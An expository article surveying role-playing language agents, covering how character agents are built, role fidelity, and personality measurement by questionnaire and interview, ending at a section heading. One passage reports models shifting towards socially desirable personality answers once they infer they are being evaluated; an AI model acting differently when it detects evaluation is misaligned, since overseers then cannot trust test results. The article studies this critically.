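# Role-Playing Language Agents: Personality, Memory and the Measurement of Role Fidelity

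## What role-playing agents are and how they are built

A role-playing agent is a large language model that speaks and acts as a particular character, together with any prompt, memory or training its builders have added for that purpose. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage it receives. The same model that drafts an office email will play Sherlock Holmes if someone asks it to. The character can be fictional, historical or invented by the user. Companies offer such agents as companions and as video game characters. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 report from the trade publication Business of Apps that put one such service, Character.AI, at more than 25 million monthly active users. This figure is second-hand and was over a year old by late 2026.

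In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play Beethoven. Its profile, the text that describes who the character is, came from Wikipedia and included his harsh musical education under his father. When a user asks how to write a quick sort, a standard sorting program, in the programming language Python, the agent stays in character by apologising and asking what on earth the user means. Alpaca, a general model of the same size with a description of Beethoven in its prompt, breaks character and writes the code. ChatGPT stays only partly in character. It denies knowing Python in a suitably courtly voice, but then compares arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging elements in a sorting algorithm, which Beethoven could not have known about.

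Role fidelity is how closely an agent's output matches its character in knowledge, personality, style, relationships and values. As ChatGPT's Beethoven suggests, an agent can have one of these without the others. Knowledge covers both what the character knows and what the character could not know. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) divide it into facts from the script, such as Tony Stark building the first Iron Man suit in a cave, and the general expertise that an inventor and businessman would have. Personality means the character's stable traits. Style is vocabulary, catchphrases and tone, and in *ChatHaruhi*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) consider it the easiest part for a language model to mimic. The agent should also reflect the character's relationships, so Harry Potter should not talk to Draco Malfoy the way he talks to Ron Weasley. Values are what the character puts first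 when two good things conflict.

Value fidelity means ranking and acting on values as the character would, which can conflict with the way developers train assistants. In *The Oscars of AI Theater*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants the model to play an enemy. A more helpful reply is then a worse performance, so a model can fail by being too nice. *Character-LLM* included Lord Voldemort among its nine characters, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a vivid portrayal of a vicious character may produce offensive text.

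### Prompts, retrieval and training

The simplest way to build an agent is to write the profile into the prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first line. A profile can be a sentence or several pages. *OSPD* (2026), a training method for consistent characters, divides each profile into identity, personality, knowledge, style and history, and pairs it with a summary of under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

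Prompting needs no training, so a new character takes minutes to create, but the model has to fill in whatever the profile leaves out. Li and colleagues examined the standard prompt of 2023, an instruction to act like a character and know everything that character knows. A model with poor recall of the story cannot follow this instruction. The prompt also does little to prevent invention, and the model's usual conversational style still shows. They also noticed that chatbots trained on human feedback avoid repeating lines from the prompt, which is a problem when fans want to hear a character's famous lines. Their own prompt therefore includes an instruction to reuse them.

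Their system, ChatHaruhi, adds retrieval, which means searching a store of text for relevant passages and pasting those into the prompt. The store here is the character's memory. Li and colleagues cut scripts, subtitles and novels into short scenes, each with at least one line addressed to the character and the character's answer. An embedding model turns every scene into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks something, the system converts the question in the same way and picks the scenes whose lists point in the closest direction, a measure known as cosine similarity. The reply is then

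a = argmax over a′ of P(a′ | s_R, D(q, R), q, H, Θ)

The agent's reply is the most probable answer given the character prompt s_R, the question q, the scenes D that the search found for q and character R, the conversation so far H, and the model's fixed parameters Θ. Only the prompt and the scenes belong to the character, so the same model can play someone else when those two change. In 2023, limited space left 1,500 tokens for scenes and 1,200 for the conversation, or roughly six to ten exchanges, so an agent could quote an old episode but lose the start of the chat.

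ChatHaruhi covered 32 characters and 54,726 dialogues, of which 22,752 came from the original works and the rest were simulated by models. The most telling example is Li Yunlong, a military commander from the Chinese television drama *Drawing Sword*. ChatGPT had little information about him but could imitate him when the prompt included the right scenes. The abstract claims gains in both automatic and human evaluation, but the sections for the quantitative results and the user study list both as still in progress. The paper therefore shows a working mechanism and side-by-side samples for three characters, but not how much retrieval helps in general.

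Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the character. Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, for each character, using between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes. To produce the scenes, GPT-3.5 read a chunk of the character's profile, listed scenes that probably took place in that period of the character's life, and wrote each one as a script that included the character's private thoughts. The researchers also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone pesters the character about things outside their world and the character responds only with confusion. Without those scenes, the model trained as Beethoven answered the Python question too.

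GPT-3.5 then rated interviews with the agents on a seven-point scale. The trained agents beat general models of the same size on personality, memory, stability and avoiding knowledge from outside their character's period, and scored about the same as ChatGPT. They did poorly on values, which Shao and colleagues tentatively attribute to shorter replies. GPT-3.5 also wrote the training scenes, so the evaluation is rather circular.

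Wang and colleagues wanted one model that could play many roles. For *RoleLLM* they chose 100 characters from film and television scripts, 95 English and 5 Chinese, and produced 168,093 training and test samples in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 answered general questions in character, with a description, catchphrases and five retrieved dialogue pairs in its prompt. They call this set-up RoleGPT. In the second, called Context-Instruct, GPT-3.5 read segments of a profile and wrote questions and answers about the character, each with a confidence score for filtering out bad ones. Human reviewers judged that 77% of a sample of responses were correct on all three of style, personality and knowledge.

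RoleLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this material, scored 38.1 on role-specific knowledge against 32.3 for RoleGPT, but only 32.9 on speaking style against RoleGPT's 57.6. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so they depend heavily on the source of the reference answers. RoleGPT generated the reference answers for the style test, while Context-Instruct generated those for the knowledge test as well as RoleLLaMA's knowledge training data. Each system therefore scored higher than the other on the test whose reference answers came from the same source as its own output or training data, which makes the scores weaker evidence about prompting versus training than they seem.

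Both projects use a stronger commercial model as teacher, whereas *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does not. The researchers argue that a language model's training text already covers thousands of characters, and that the model only needs help to bring that knowledge out. Their method, Ditto, starts with the Wikipedia articles of about 4,000 characters. The model takes two profiles and writes questions that one character could answer and the other could not. It then answers in character using the relevant profile, as a kind of reading comprehension. For the final training step, the researchers replace the profile with a brief introduction, so that the model has to draw the facts from its own parameters.

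Ditto raised the largest model's identity score from 0.54 to 0.90. This score is how often GPT-4-Turbo could pick the right character out of four from the dialogue. The knowledge score rose less, from 4.92 to 6.64 out of 10, and stayed below GPT-4's 7.62. These gains look somewhat larger because the researchers started with versions of the Qwen chat models from which they had removed existing role-play training. When they varied the teacher model, a model trained on a weaker teacher's dialogues still became better than the teacher at holding an identity, while small models gained little knowledge even from a much stronger teacher. A character's voice is therefore easier to teach than facts, which depend mostly on what the model knew before role-play training.

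More recent work uses dialogue from the books themselves. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract 29,798 conversations from 771 books, along with plot summaries, motives and profiles for 17,966 characters. They then trained two open models to speak each character's lines in the original scene. The corpus is a little less authentic than its description suggests, because the actions and inner thoughts that accompany the novelists' dialogue may have been inferred by the extracting model.

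### From templates to personality

Wang, Chen and Xiao divide the history of role-playing agents into three stages. In the first, programs filled in templates or followed rules. In the second, language models learned to imitate a style. After ChatGPT, a one-sentence prompt was enough to make a model play a British nobleman, for example, though it tended to slip out of character after a few turns or a change of scene. In the third stage, researchers model personality, memory and decisions. Wang, Chen and Xiao place Character-LLM, ChatHaruhi, Ditto and CoSER here. They also single out a 2021 system as an early step beyond templates. It used transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, sorted the relationships between characters into friendly, hostile and neutral, and predicted who would speak next.

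*The Oscars of AI Theater* describes a similar progression in the datasets. Persona-Chat, a 2018 collection of about 10,000 conversations by paid volunteers, described each speaker in a few plain sentences, saying for example that the speaker likes role-playing games and has a mother who is a physician. Later datasets describe whole characters, with relationships and a past. The stages overlap a good deal, though. ChatHaruhi, for example, handles personality with a supplementary note in the prompt, and most of the system is devoted to reproducing how a character talks.

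The newer work takes its account of personality from psychology. The Big Five model describes a person by five continuous traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers measure these traits with a standard set of statements, such as "I am talkative", which the person rates from strong disagreement to strong agreement. These statements are called Likert items. Researchers reverse the ratings for statements that describe the opposite of a trait, then combine the ratings into a score for each trait.

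The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices, such as thinking or feeling. It is very popular, but many personality psychologists distrust it. Most people score nearer the middle of each dimension than the ends, so splitting each dimension in the middle can give two similar people opposite letters, and many people get a different type when they retake the test weeks later. Matching a character's MBTI type is therefore a cruder test of an agent than matching a set of trait scores.

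To score free conversation, researchers can ask people to rate it or use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses. Developers also use reward models as a training signal. Another common option is an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to score or compare responses, such as GPT-3.5 in *Character-LLM*. Judges are quick and cheap, but Wang and colleagues warn in *CoSER* that they can favour an answer for its length or its position in the prompt. Judges may also lack the knowledge of the character needed to detect mistakes.

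### How the reviews divide the field

Surveys divide this literature in several ways, partly because "persona" has two meanings. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing, where the model is given a persona, from personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes demographic personas ("a mathematician"), established characters, and individualized personas developed from one person's data. A single agent can combine all three. For example, an agent that tutors one student as Socrates has the demographic persona of an ancient Greek philosopher, the established character of Socrates, and an individualized persona shaped by the lessons so far. *The Oscars of AI Theater* instead divides the field by engineering task into data, models and their alignment,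 agent architecture, and evaluation.

*Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic of these reviews and deals with evaluation. Chen, Yao and colleagues retrieved 1,676 papers from 2021 to 2024 and kept 122. They coded each for six attributes of the agent (activity history, beliefs and values, demographics, psychological traits, skills, social relationships), seven kinds of task and seven groups of metrics. Under their guideline, a researcher first lists the agent's attributes and picks the metric groups that go with them, then does the same for the task. For an agent with an activity history, for example, the researcher would check the output against outside facts, check its internal consistency and measure the text itself.

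The pairings are based on the metrics that earlier papers used most often, but frequent use does not make a metric valid. For beliefs and values, the guideline recommends psychological metrics together with metrics of bias, fairness and ethics. A faithful portrayal of Voldemort would score badly on the bias, fairness and ethics metrics. For social relationships, the reviewers found no established agent-oriented metrics and had to derive a suggestion from social theory. They also excluded studies of agents that serve mainly as chatbots, so their sample leans towards simulations of people and societies. The guideline therefore applies only partly to testing an agent that plays a character such as Hermione Granger.

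Wang, Chen and Xiao's review wrongly describes CoSER as drawn from "massive Chinese online novels". Its creators took the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads' "Best Books Ever" list and obtained the text of 771. Papers that use the corpus support this. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports the same 771 books and 17,966 characters, and *EvolvTrip* (2025) uses 20 of the books that are free to read on Project Gutenberg. *MemRole* (2026) chose its own 75 novels from the same Goodreads list. The corpus may not be entirely English, since *OSPD* mentions keeping both Chinese and English characters, but it consists of famous books rather than web serials. This matters for the results because a model's training before role-play probably included a great deal of text about famous books.

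The same survey describes Ditto less accurately. Wang, Chen and Xiao credit it to "Chen et al., 2023" and say it has separate character folders and a "world consensus library" for shared memory. Lu and colleagues, who built Ditto, describe steps of collecting profiles, simulating dialogue and fine-tuning, which include neither feature. Readers need the original paper to find out what a system does or what it scored.

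### Kinds of evidence

No single test covers an agent's knowledge, personality, style, relationships and values, and a good result on one is a poor predictor of the rest. Researchers have settled on several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires and interviews, as in InCharacter, which tests agents with psychological scales | Do the agent's measured traits match those that people ascribe to the character? |
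| Experiments on profiles | Does giving a model personality scores change how it behaves? |
| Experiments on memory, as in CHARMAP, which retrieves passages about a character's past | Do past events in the prompt lead the agent to the character's own decisions? |
| Tests over time | Does the agent respect what the character knows at a given point in the story, and does the character survive a long conversation? |
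| Staged conversations | Do the agent's facts shift according to who is speaking to it? |
| Value questionnaires and dilemmas | Does the agent rank values as the character would, and act accordingly? |
| Human ratings and reward models | Do people find the portrayal convincing, and can a model predict their ratings? |
| Checks on LLM judges, including the flaw-counting judges of CoSER | When can an automatic score stand in for a human one? |

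## Measuring a character's personality by questionnaire and interview

Researchers can test whether an agent has its character's personality by giving it a personality test. They compare the agent's trait scores with the traits that people ascribe to the character, and a closer match means higher personality fidelity. The same test works for both Hermione Granger and James Bond, whereas tests of knowledge need new questions for every character.

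### From answers to a trait score

The Big Five Inventory is a psychological scale with 44 items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For reverse-scored items, the scorer replaces the rating r with 6 − r, so a 2 becomes a 4. The score for a trait is then the average rating of its items.

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) lists a similar set of 50 items, ten for each trait. "I am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, and "I don't talk a lot" counts against it. Kruijssen and Emmons (2025), in *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, give the scoring rule for a 50-item test of this kind. With five extraversion items on each side, the score is

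E = 1 + (20 + sum of the five ratings for − sum of the five ratings against) / 10

This gives the same result as reversing and averaging. An agent that strongly agrees with all ten items scores 1 + (20 + 25 − 25) / 10 = 3, the middle of the scale. The reversed items therefore prevent an agent from scoring as an extravert just by agreeing with everything.

*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the main study of personality tests for characters, includes an example in which a questionnaire and an interview gave different scores for the same item. The item was "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", which counts towards openness, and the agent played Zhong Li, an elegant and mysterious man from the video game *Genshin Impact*. When the researchers asked for a number, the agent chose 1. When they asked in conversation whether he values such experiences, the agent replied that art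 is everywhere in his homeland and transcends reality, and a second model converted that answer to a 5.

The inventory has ten openness items, so this one item moves the trait score by (5 − 1) / 10, or 0.4. The full test gave an openness score of 2.3 by self-report and 3.7 by interview, so several other answers must have changed too. Fans consider Zhong Li open, and only the interview rated him that way.

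### Why self-report fails for characters

In a self-report test, the agent picks the ratings itself. Wang and colleagues' prompt told the agent to reply with only a number, which is hard to combine with an instruction to speak in the voice of a character such as Zhong Li. Some agents refused because they were playing uncooperative characters, and the researchers recorded these refusals as "neutral", a 3. This scoring treats a refusal as having no opinion, although it may be good acting and is certainly evidence of how agreeable the character is.

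More seriously, the score may not match how the agent behaves. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may misunderstand the scale's instructions or fall back on biases from their training data. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which several families of models moved towards the socially desirable end of Big Five traits once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Such a shift is an error when the agent is playing an unkind character such as Draco Malfoy.

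### How InCharacter interviews an agent

InCharacter turns the questionnaire into an interview. A language model rewrites every item as an open-ended question, and a person checks the result. The interviewer asks each question in a fresh conversation, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The agent answers in character and in its own words.

Another language model then scores the answers, and Wang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Option conversion turns each answer into a rating from 1 to 5 for the original item, then applies the usual scoring rule. Even GPT-4 often misjudged how strongly an agent agreed with a statement, so the researchers tried dimension-specific conversion, which replaces "agree" and "disagree" with labels that name the trait, such as "extroverted" and "introverted". In expert rating, the scoring model receives a description of the trait and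 reads the relevant answers, either all at once or three or four at a time, then scores the trait directly. It can therefore give more weight to a revealing answer than to an evasive one.

The scoring model might draw on fans' opinions of a famous character from its training data, so the researchers removed the character's name for dimension-specific conversion and expert rating. This only partly solves the problem, because Zhong Li calls himself the Geo Archon, his title in *Genshin Impact*, in the published samples. A model trained on text about the game could easily identify him from that.

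To check the scoring models, the researchers rated 100 cases by hand for each method. GPT-4's expert ratings were less than one point from the human rating in 82 cases, exactly one point away in 14, and more than one point away in 4. With plain option conversion, the counts were 57, 28 and 15.

### What the interviews found

The main experiment used 32 agents, all running on GPT-3.5. Half had profiles and dialogue from ChatHaruhi and half from RoleLLM. The characters included Severus Snape, Shrek and one real person, the singer Jim Morrison. The researchers tested the agents on 14 scales, including the Big Five Inventory, 16Personalities (a popular online test that gives MBTI-style types) and shorter scales for things like empathy, love of money and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

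For the Big Five and 16Personalities, the correct answers came from the Personality Database, a website where fans vote on characters' personalities. If more than 60% of voters chose one side of a trait, the character got that label, and if fewer than 40% did, it got the opposite one. The researchers excluded anything in between as ambiguous. They also recruited two or three people who knew each character to label it on all 14 scales. The average agreement between these annotators was a kappa of about 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.77 on 16Personalities to 0.44 on a scale that includes a "lying" trait, on which a high score, despite the name, means honesty.

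The table shows the percentage of labels that the agents matched, as scored by GPT-4. A whole profile counts as correct only if every unambiguous trait is correct.

| Method | Big Five, single traits | Big Five, whole profiles | 16Personalities, single dimensions | 16Personalities, whole profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63.3 | 7.3 | 65.6 | 21.9 |
| Self-report after reasoning aloud | 67.1 | 9.4 | 66.9 | 24.0 |
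| Interview, option conversion | 64.3 | 6.2 | 75.5 | 34.4 |
| Interview, dimension-specific conversion | 72.2 | 14.6 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| Interview, expert rating in batches | 76.6 | 31.2 | 80.7 | 44.8 |

Each trait has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match about half of them, and self-report is not far above that. The interview with expert rating does considerably better, but on the Big Five hardly any of the improvement comes from the open questions alone. When GPT-4 scored the answers by plain option conversion, it matched 64.3% of traits, compared with 63.3% for self-report. Naming the trait in the answer options raised the figure to 72.2%, and having the scoring model rate the trait directly raised it to 76.6%.

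The abstract of the paper gives the highest number, 80.7%, and later readers often quote it as the accuracy of role-playing agents. It is the accuracy for single dimensions of 16Personalities. Only 44.8% of the agents, about 14 of the 32, had the right four-letter type. The two figures differ so much because the chances multiply. If an agent gets each of four dimensions right with a probability of 0.807, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right with a probability of

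0.807 × 0.807 × 0.807 × 0.807 ≈ 0.42

If an agent has a 0.766 chance of matching its character on each of five traits, and the traits are independent, it has a 26% chance of matching on all five. The observed values of 44.8% and 31.2% are higher, partly because ambiguous traits were not counted and partly, perhaps, because the errors clustered in certain characters. Most agents therefore got at least one trait wrong, and it might well be the trait that defines the character.

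The average also hides large differences between traits. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, expert rating matched 94% of the labels for agreeableness and about 75% for openness and conscientiousness, but only 59% for extraversion and 57% for neuroticism, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Agents on Character.AI matched only 52% of Big Five labels. Wang and colleagues found that the agents agreed with 66% of the questions and disagreed with 17%. An agent that agrees with everything ends up near the middle of each trait, as the extraversion formula shows. Asked whether he tends to worry that things will get worse, the service's Zhong Li said that he often does and frequently thinks about worst cases. The ChatHaruhi version answered that worrying solves nothing and that one should calmly look for solutions, which suits the character better. These results describe Character.AI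 as it was a few years ago.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interviews measure personality more accurately than self-report and that good agents reproduce their characters well. The accuracy figures cannot establish both points on their own, because each figure depends on the agent's acting as well as on the test. If the agents acted badly, even a perfect test would produce low scores. The hand-rated cases are better evidence for the method, since they show that GPT-4's ratings of the interviews are similar to a person's. The interview scores also varied more between characters, with an average standard deviation of 1.03 points on the Big Five against 0.71 for self-report. One would expect this if self-report answers partly reflect the underlying model's own tendencies.

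### Results from newer models

The scores in *InCharacter* are for models that were current in 2023 and early 2024. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) ran similar interviews with GPT-4.1 in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, using 60 MBTI questions and 120 Big Five questions. Their 15 characters came from Japanese comics and animation, including Son Goku and Light Yagami, and the labels again came from the Personality Database. An agent with ordinary retrieval matched 65% of the MBTI letters and 72% of the Big Five labels. Their own system, Amadeus, looks for passages that reveal a character's traits and adds a description of those traits to the prompt. It matched 85% of the MBTI letters and 81.3% of the Big Five labels.

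In the character-by-character results, Amadeus got the whole profile right for 8 of 15 characters on the MBTI and 5 of 15 on the Big Five. Multiplying the per-dimension accuracies gives almost exactly these numbers, since 0.85 to the fourth power is 0.52, or 7.8 characters, and 0.813 to the fifth power is 0.36, or 5.3 characters. In one of the incorrect profiles, the agent playing Mikoto Misaka got three of the five Big Five traits wrong.

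These percentages are a little higher than InCharacter's, but they do not show how much the models have improved, because the characters, source material and language were all different (the 2025 dataset is in Korean). With only 15 characters, each correct profile adds almost seven percentage points to the result. The gap between ordinary retrieval and Amadeus is better evidence, because both ran on the same model with the same characters.

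In 2026, researchers use the interview mostly as a tool. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) obtained MBTI types from self-reports, interviews and fan votes, then added them to agents' prompts. Types from all three sources raised role-playing scores by a similar amount. This is little evidence of which type was correct, but it suggests that the choice of method matters less for improving role-playing than for measuring personality.

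### Do the scales measure anything in a language model?

Psychologists developed these scales for people, and researchers disagree about whether the scores mean anything for a language model. The dispute involves both reliability, which is whether a test gives stable results, and validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliable scores aren't necessarily valid, since a model that answered 3 to every item would get perfectly stable but meaningless scores.

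Early debate was about whether questionnaires measure a model's personality reliably. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli reported that a model's measured personality changed with the wording of the test instructions. Huang, Jiao and colleagues responded in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) with a much larger experiment that included the instructions Gupta and colleagues had tried. They created 2,500 versions of the Big Five Inventory by combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways to label the answer options and two orders for those options.

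GPT-3.5's scores stayed close together in all but 77 of these versions. The outliers were nearly all in Arabic or Chinese, with numbered options in descending order. The scores also remained stable in tests repeated every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, although OpenAI updated the model during that period. These results are good evidence that the answers are not random.

Huang and colleagues also note that the model's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large group of people. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's measures how much one respondent varies across rewordings of the test. A single person retaking the test would be a fairer comparison.

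Stable answers would be useful if they showed how a chatbot comes across to its users. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 chatbots based on GPT-4o. Each had a prompt that made it, for instance, extremely energetic or extremely unkind, and a job such as planning a trip or conducting a job interview. The chatbots filled in three Big Five scales. Then 500 people each completed a task with one chatbot and rated its personality.

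The three self-report scales agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Their correlation with the users' ratings was only 0.20 for extraversion, 0.23 for openness, 0.24 for conscientiousness and 0.33 for neuroticism, but it reached 0.58 for agreeableness. The self-reports were also barely related to how much people liked using the chatbot, with no correlation stronger than 0.17 in either direction. The users' own ratings were much more strongly related to the quality of the experience, with a correlation of 0.76 for conscientiousness in the travel-planning task.

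Defenders of the scales can cite several studies. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues showed that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts. Kruijssen and Emmons found that agents based on GPT-4o and o1 answered Big Five and MBTI tests largely in line with the personalities in their prompts. This shows that a model can answer a questionnaire as instructed, but it might not behave that way elsewhere. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), the agents' Big Five scores hardly changed between the start and the end of a series of dialogues, which is further evidence of reliability.

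Another reply is that a single user is a poor judge. Each chatbot in the experiment by Zou and colleagues had only one rater, who answered 15 items after a short task, and noisy ratings lower any correlation. The scales also cover human experiences, and an item about surprise parties makes little sense for a chatbot that manages projects.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed both objections. He wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five highly reliable factors. He then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. After a correction for noise in the ratings, four of the five factors still had correlations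 near zero. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40, so self-reports do seem to give some indication of how verbose a model is.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' coherent trait profiles did not predict their choices. The strongest reply is that the Big Five predict specific acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, notes that the correlation between a trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in humans. The paper therefore compares the Big Five with questions about what the model intends to do in a specific task. The 11 models then played a risky card game, answered under social pressure, judged their own confidence and sorted words in a test of implicit bias.

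When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, excluding the implicit-bias test, which is about as high as in people. Correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour stayed near zero. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only one showed a statistically significant relationship in the expected direction. A correlation as weak as the one in people would often go undetected in a single combination, but it should have appeared in the averages.

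Moving the task to a separate conversation removed most of the advantage of the specific questions. For yielding to social pressure, the correlation between answers and behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models had apparently acted in line with their answers because those answers were still in the conversation. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different character descriptions and ran the tests again. The descriptions made the self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A character prompt can therefore give an agent a distinct and stable self-description without making its behaviour match. The descriptions were of ordinary invented people, so a model might do better with a character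 it knows from hundreds of pages of fiction, though none of these studies tested that.

### Is the interview any better?

Most of this evidence concerns questionnaires, but interviews only partly avoid the problem. An agent still describes itself when it answers "Do you value artistic experiences?", and one that praises art might not choose to visit a museum in a scene. *InCharacter* compares interview answers with fans' labels, not with what the agents do in a scene, so it does not show that interviews predict behaviour.

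Using a language model as the scorer raises a further doubt, because two models can agree with each other and both miss what a human would notice. Contreras found that self-reports on responsiveness, one of his five factors, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by LLM judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. GPT-4's close match with human ratings in *InCharacter* is reassuring, but it covers 100 cases on one scale, and the raters were the researchers themselves.

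A better test might start from behaviour, for example by describing a situation and asking the agent what it would do. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test called TRAIT, which had fewer refusals and higher validity than the self-assessment scales it was compared with. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built situations directly from questionnaire statements. Across 25 models, agreement with a statement was a poor predictor of the choice made in the matching situation.

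Researchers can also assess personality from ordinary conversation instead of a test. In *PsyPlay* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents with assigned Big Five traits discussed everyday problems such as stress at work. GPT-3.5 then labelled the traits the speakers showed in each dialogue. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 499 of 567 cases (88%), but agreement was only 79% for extraversion. Yang and colleagues think the topics may explain the lower figure, because anyone giving advice sounds fairly outgoing. PRISM, the method in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), also infers personality from behaviour.

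Rating conversations measures the behavior users will actually see, but the result depends on the topic. A character who never meets a stranger in the test dialogues has no chance to show shyness, whereas a questionnaire is designed to cover every trait.

### What fan votes can tell us

All of these comparisons need a correct answer, and it is not obvious what that would be for a fictional character such as Zhong Li, who cannot take the test. Researchers can ask real people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later, compared with about 70% for agents that knew only the person's demographic details.

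The Personality Database instead records users' votes on characters' personalities. In *MBTI Personality Prediction for Fictional Characters Using Movie Scripts*, Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) collected the site's MBTI votes for 28,653 characters. They compare the votes to a friend's description of someone, which earlier research found to be a fairly accurate way to determine a person's MBTI type. The site hides earlier votes from users while they vote. After removing characters with very few votes or little agreement, the researchers found that an average voter agreed with the majority about 94% of the time.

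Such high agreement shows that fans share a view of the character, perhaps partly because they have read the same discussions. Hiding the votes on the voting page does not make them independent if fans have already known for years that, for example, Morpheus from *The Matrix* is "an ENFJ".

The Big Five votes are weaker. Sang and colleagues found so few that only 1,346 characters with dialogue remained in their data. The site also uses a variant of the Big Five with traits such as "limbic or calm" and "accommodating or egocentric". *InCharacter* compares scores from the standard inventory with these labels, so some mismatches may come from the different definitions. This could be one reason, along with the extra trait, that its agents did worse on the Big Five than on 16Personalities.

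Vote percentages also reflect voters' confidence rather than the strength of a trait. A character whom 95% of voters call extraverted may be only mildly extraverted. Wang and colleagues therefore took only the type from the website and used their own annotators for the exact scores.

The researchers selected those annotators by comparing their answers with the website's, so the annotators did not provide an independent check. Anyone who disagreed on one or two labels had to explain why, and anyone who disagreed on more did not take part. Even so, accuracy fell when the annotators' labels replaced the fans'. Expert rating dropped from 76.7% to 67.5% on the Big Five and from 80.7% to 73.6% on 16Personalities. Self-report dropped less on the Big Five, from 63.3% to 60.1%, so expert rating's lead there shrank from 13 points to 7.

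Wang and colleagues argue that the website is more accurate because it has many more voters. That is plausible, but the models' training data may also have included the website or forums that repeat its verdicts. Hiding the character's name from the scoring model does not rule this out, because the agent must still be told whom to play. On another benchmark, Peng and Chen found that hiding the name from the agent lowered GPT-4o's score for character consistency from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5 but barely changed LLaMA 3.1's. Names therefore give some models some information, though the effect on that benchmark was small.

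A single label also cannot show how a character changes. James Bond's personality has varied over the decades, but *InCharacter* tests him against one fixed label. Other crowd sources have the same limitation. For example, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses ratings from the website OpenPsychometrics, which cover characters such as Jimmy McGill, whose transformation is the plot of *Better Call Saul*.

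The fans' view is the right standard for judging whether an audience would recognise the character, since the audience consists of people like them, but it cannot show whether the agent has understood the text better or worse than its readers. A careful reader may have good reasons to think that most fans misjudge Snape, and an agent that plays him according to that reading would lose points. A character that a user has just invented has no fan votes, so the closest substitute is to ask the user.

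## Experiments that build characters from personality scores

Researchers can also choose scores on a personality scale first and then build the agent from them. This suits invented characters, because a user can easily decide that a new villain is introverted and quarrelsome before writing any of his dialogue.

The table shows four ways to give a model this information, with Draco Malfoy as the character. The INTJ type (introverted, intuitive, thinking, judging) comes from an experiment by Peng and Chen. The other entries are made-up examples.

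| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Type in the prompt | An explanation of the four MBTI choices, then "Your MBTI traits are: INTJ" |
| Scores in the prompt | "Your agreeableness score is 1 out of 10", with a similar line for each of the other four traits |
| Training dialogue from a scale item | A question about whether he sympathises with other people's feelings, and Malfoy's reply that he has better things to do than dry Longbottom's tears |
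| 26 indicators | Agreeableness 1, neuroticism 4, power 5, benevolence 1, competing in conflicts 5, and 21 more scores from 1 to 5, plus a short description |

### Training on scale items and on 26 indicators

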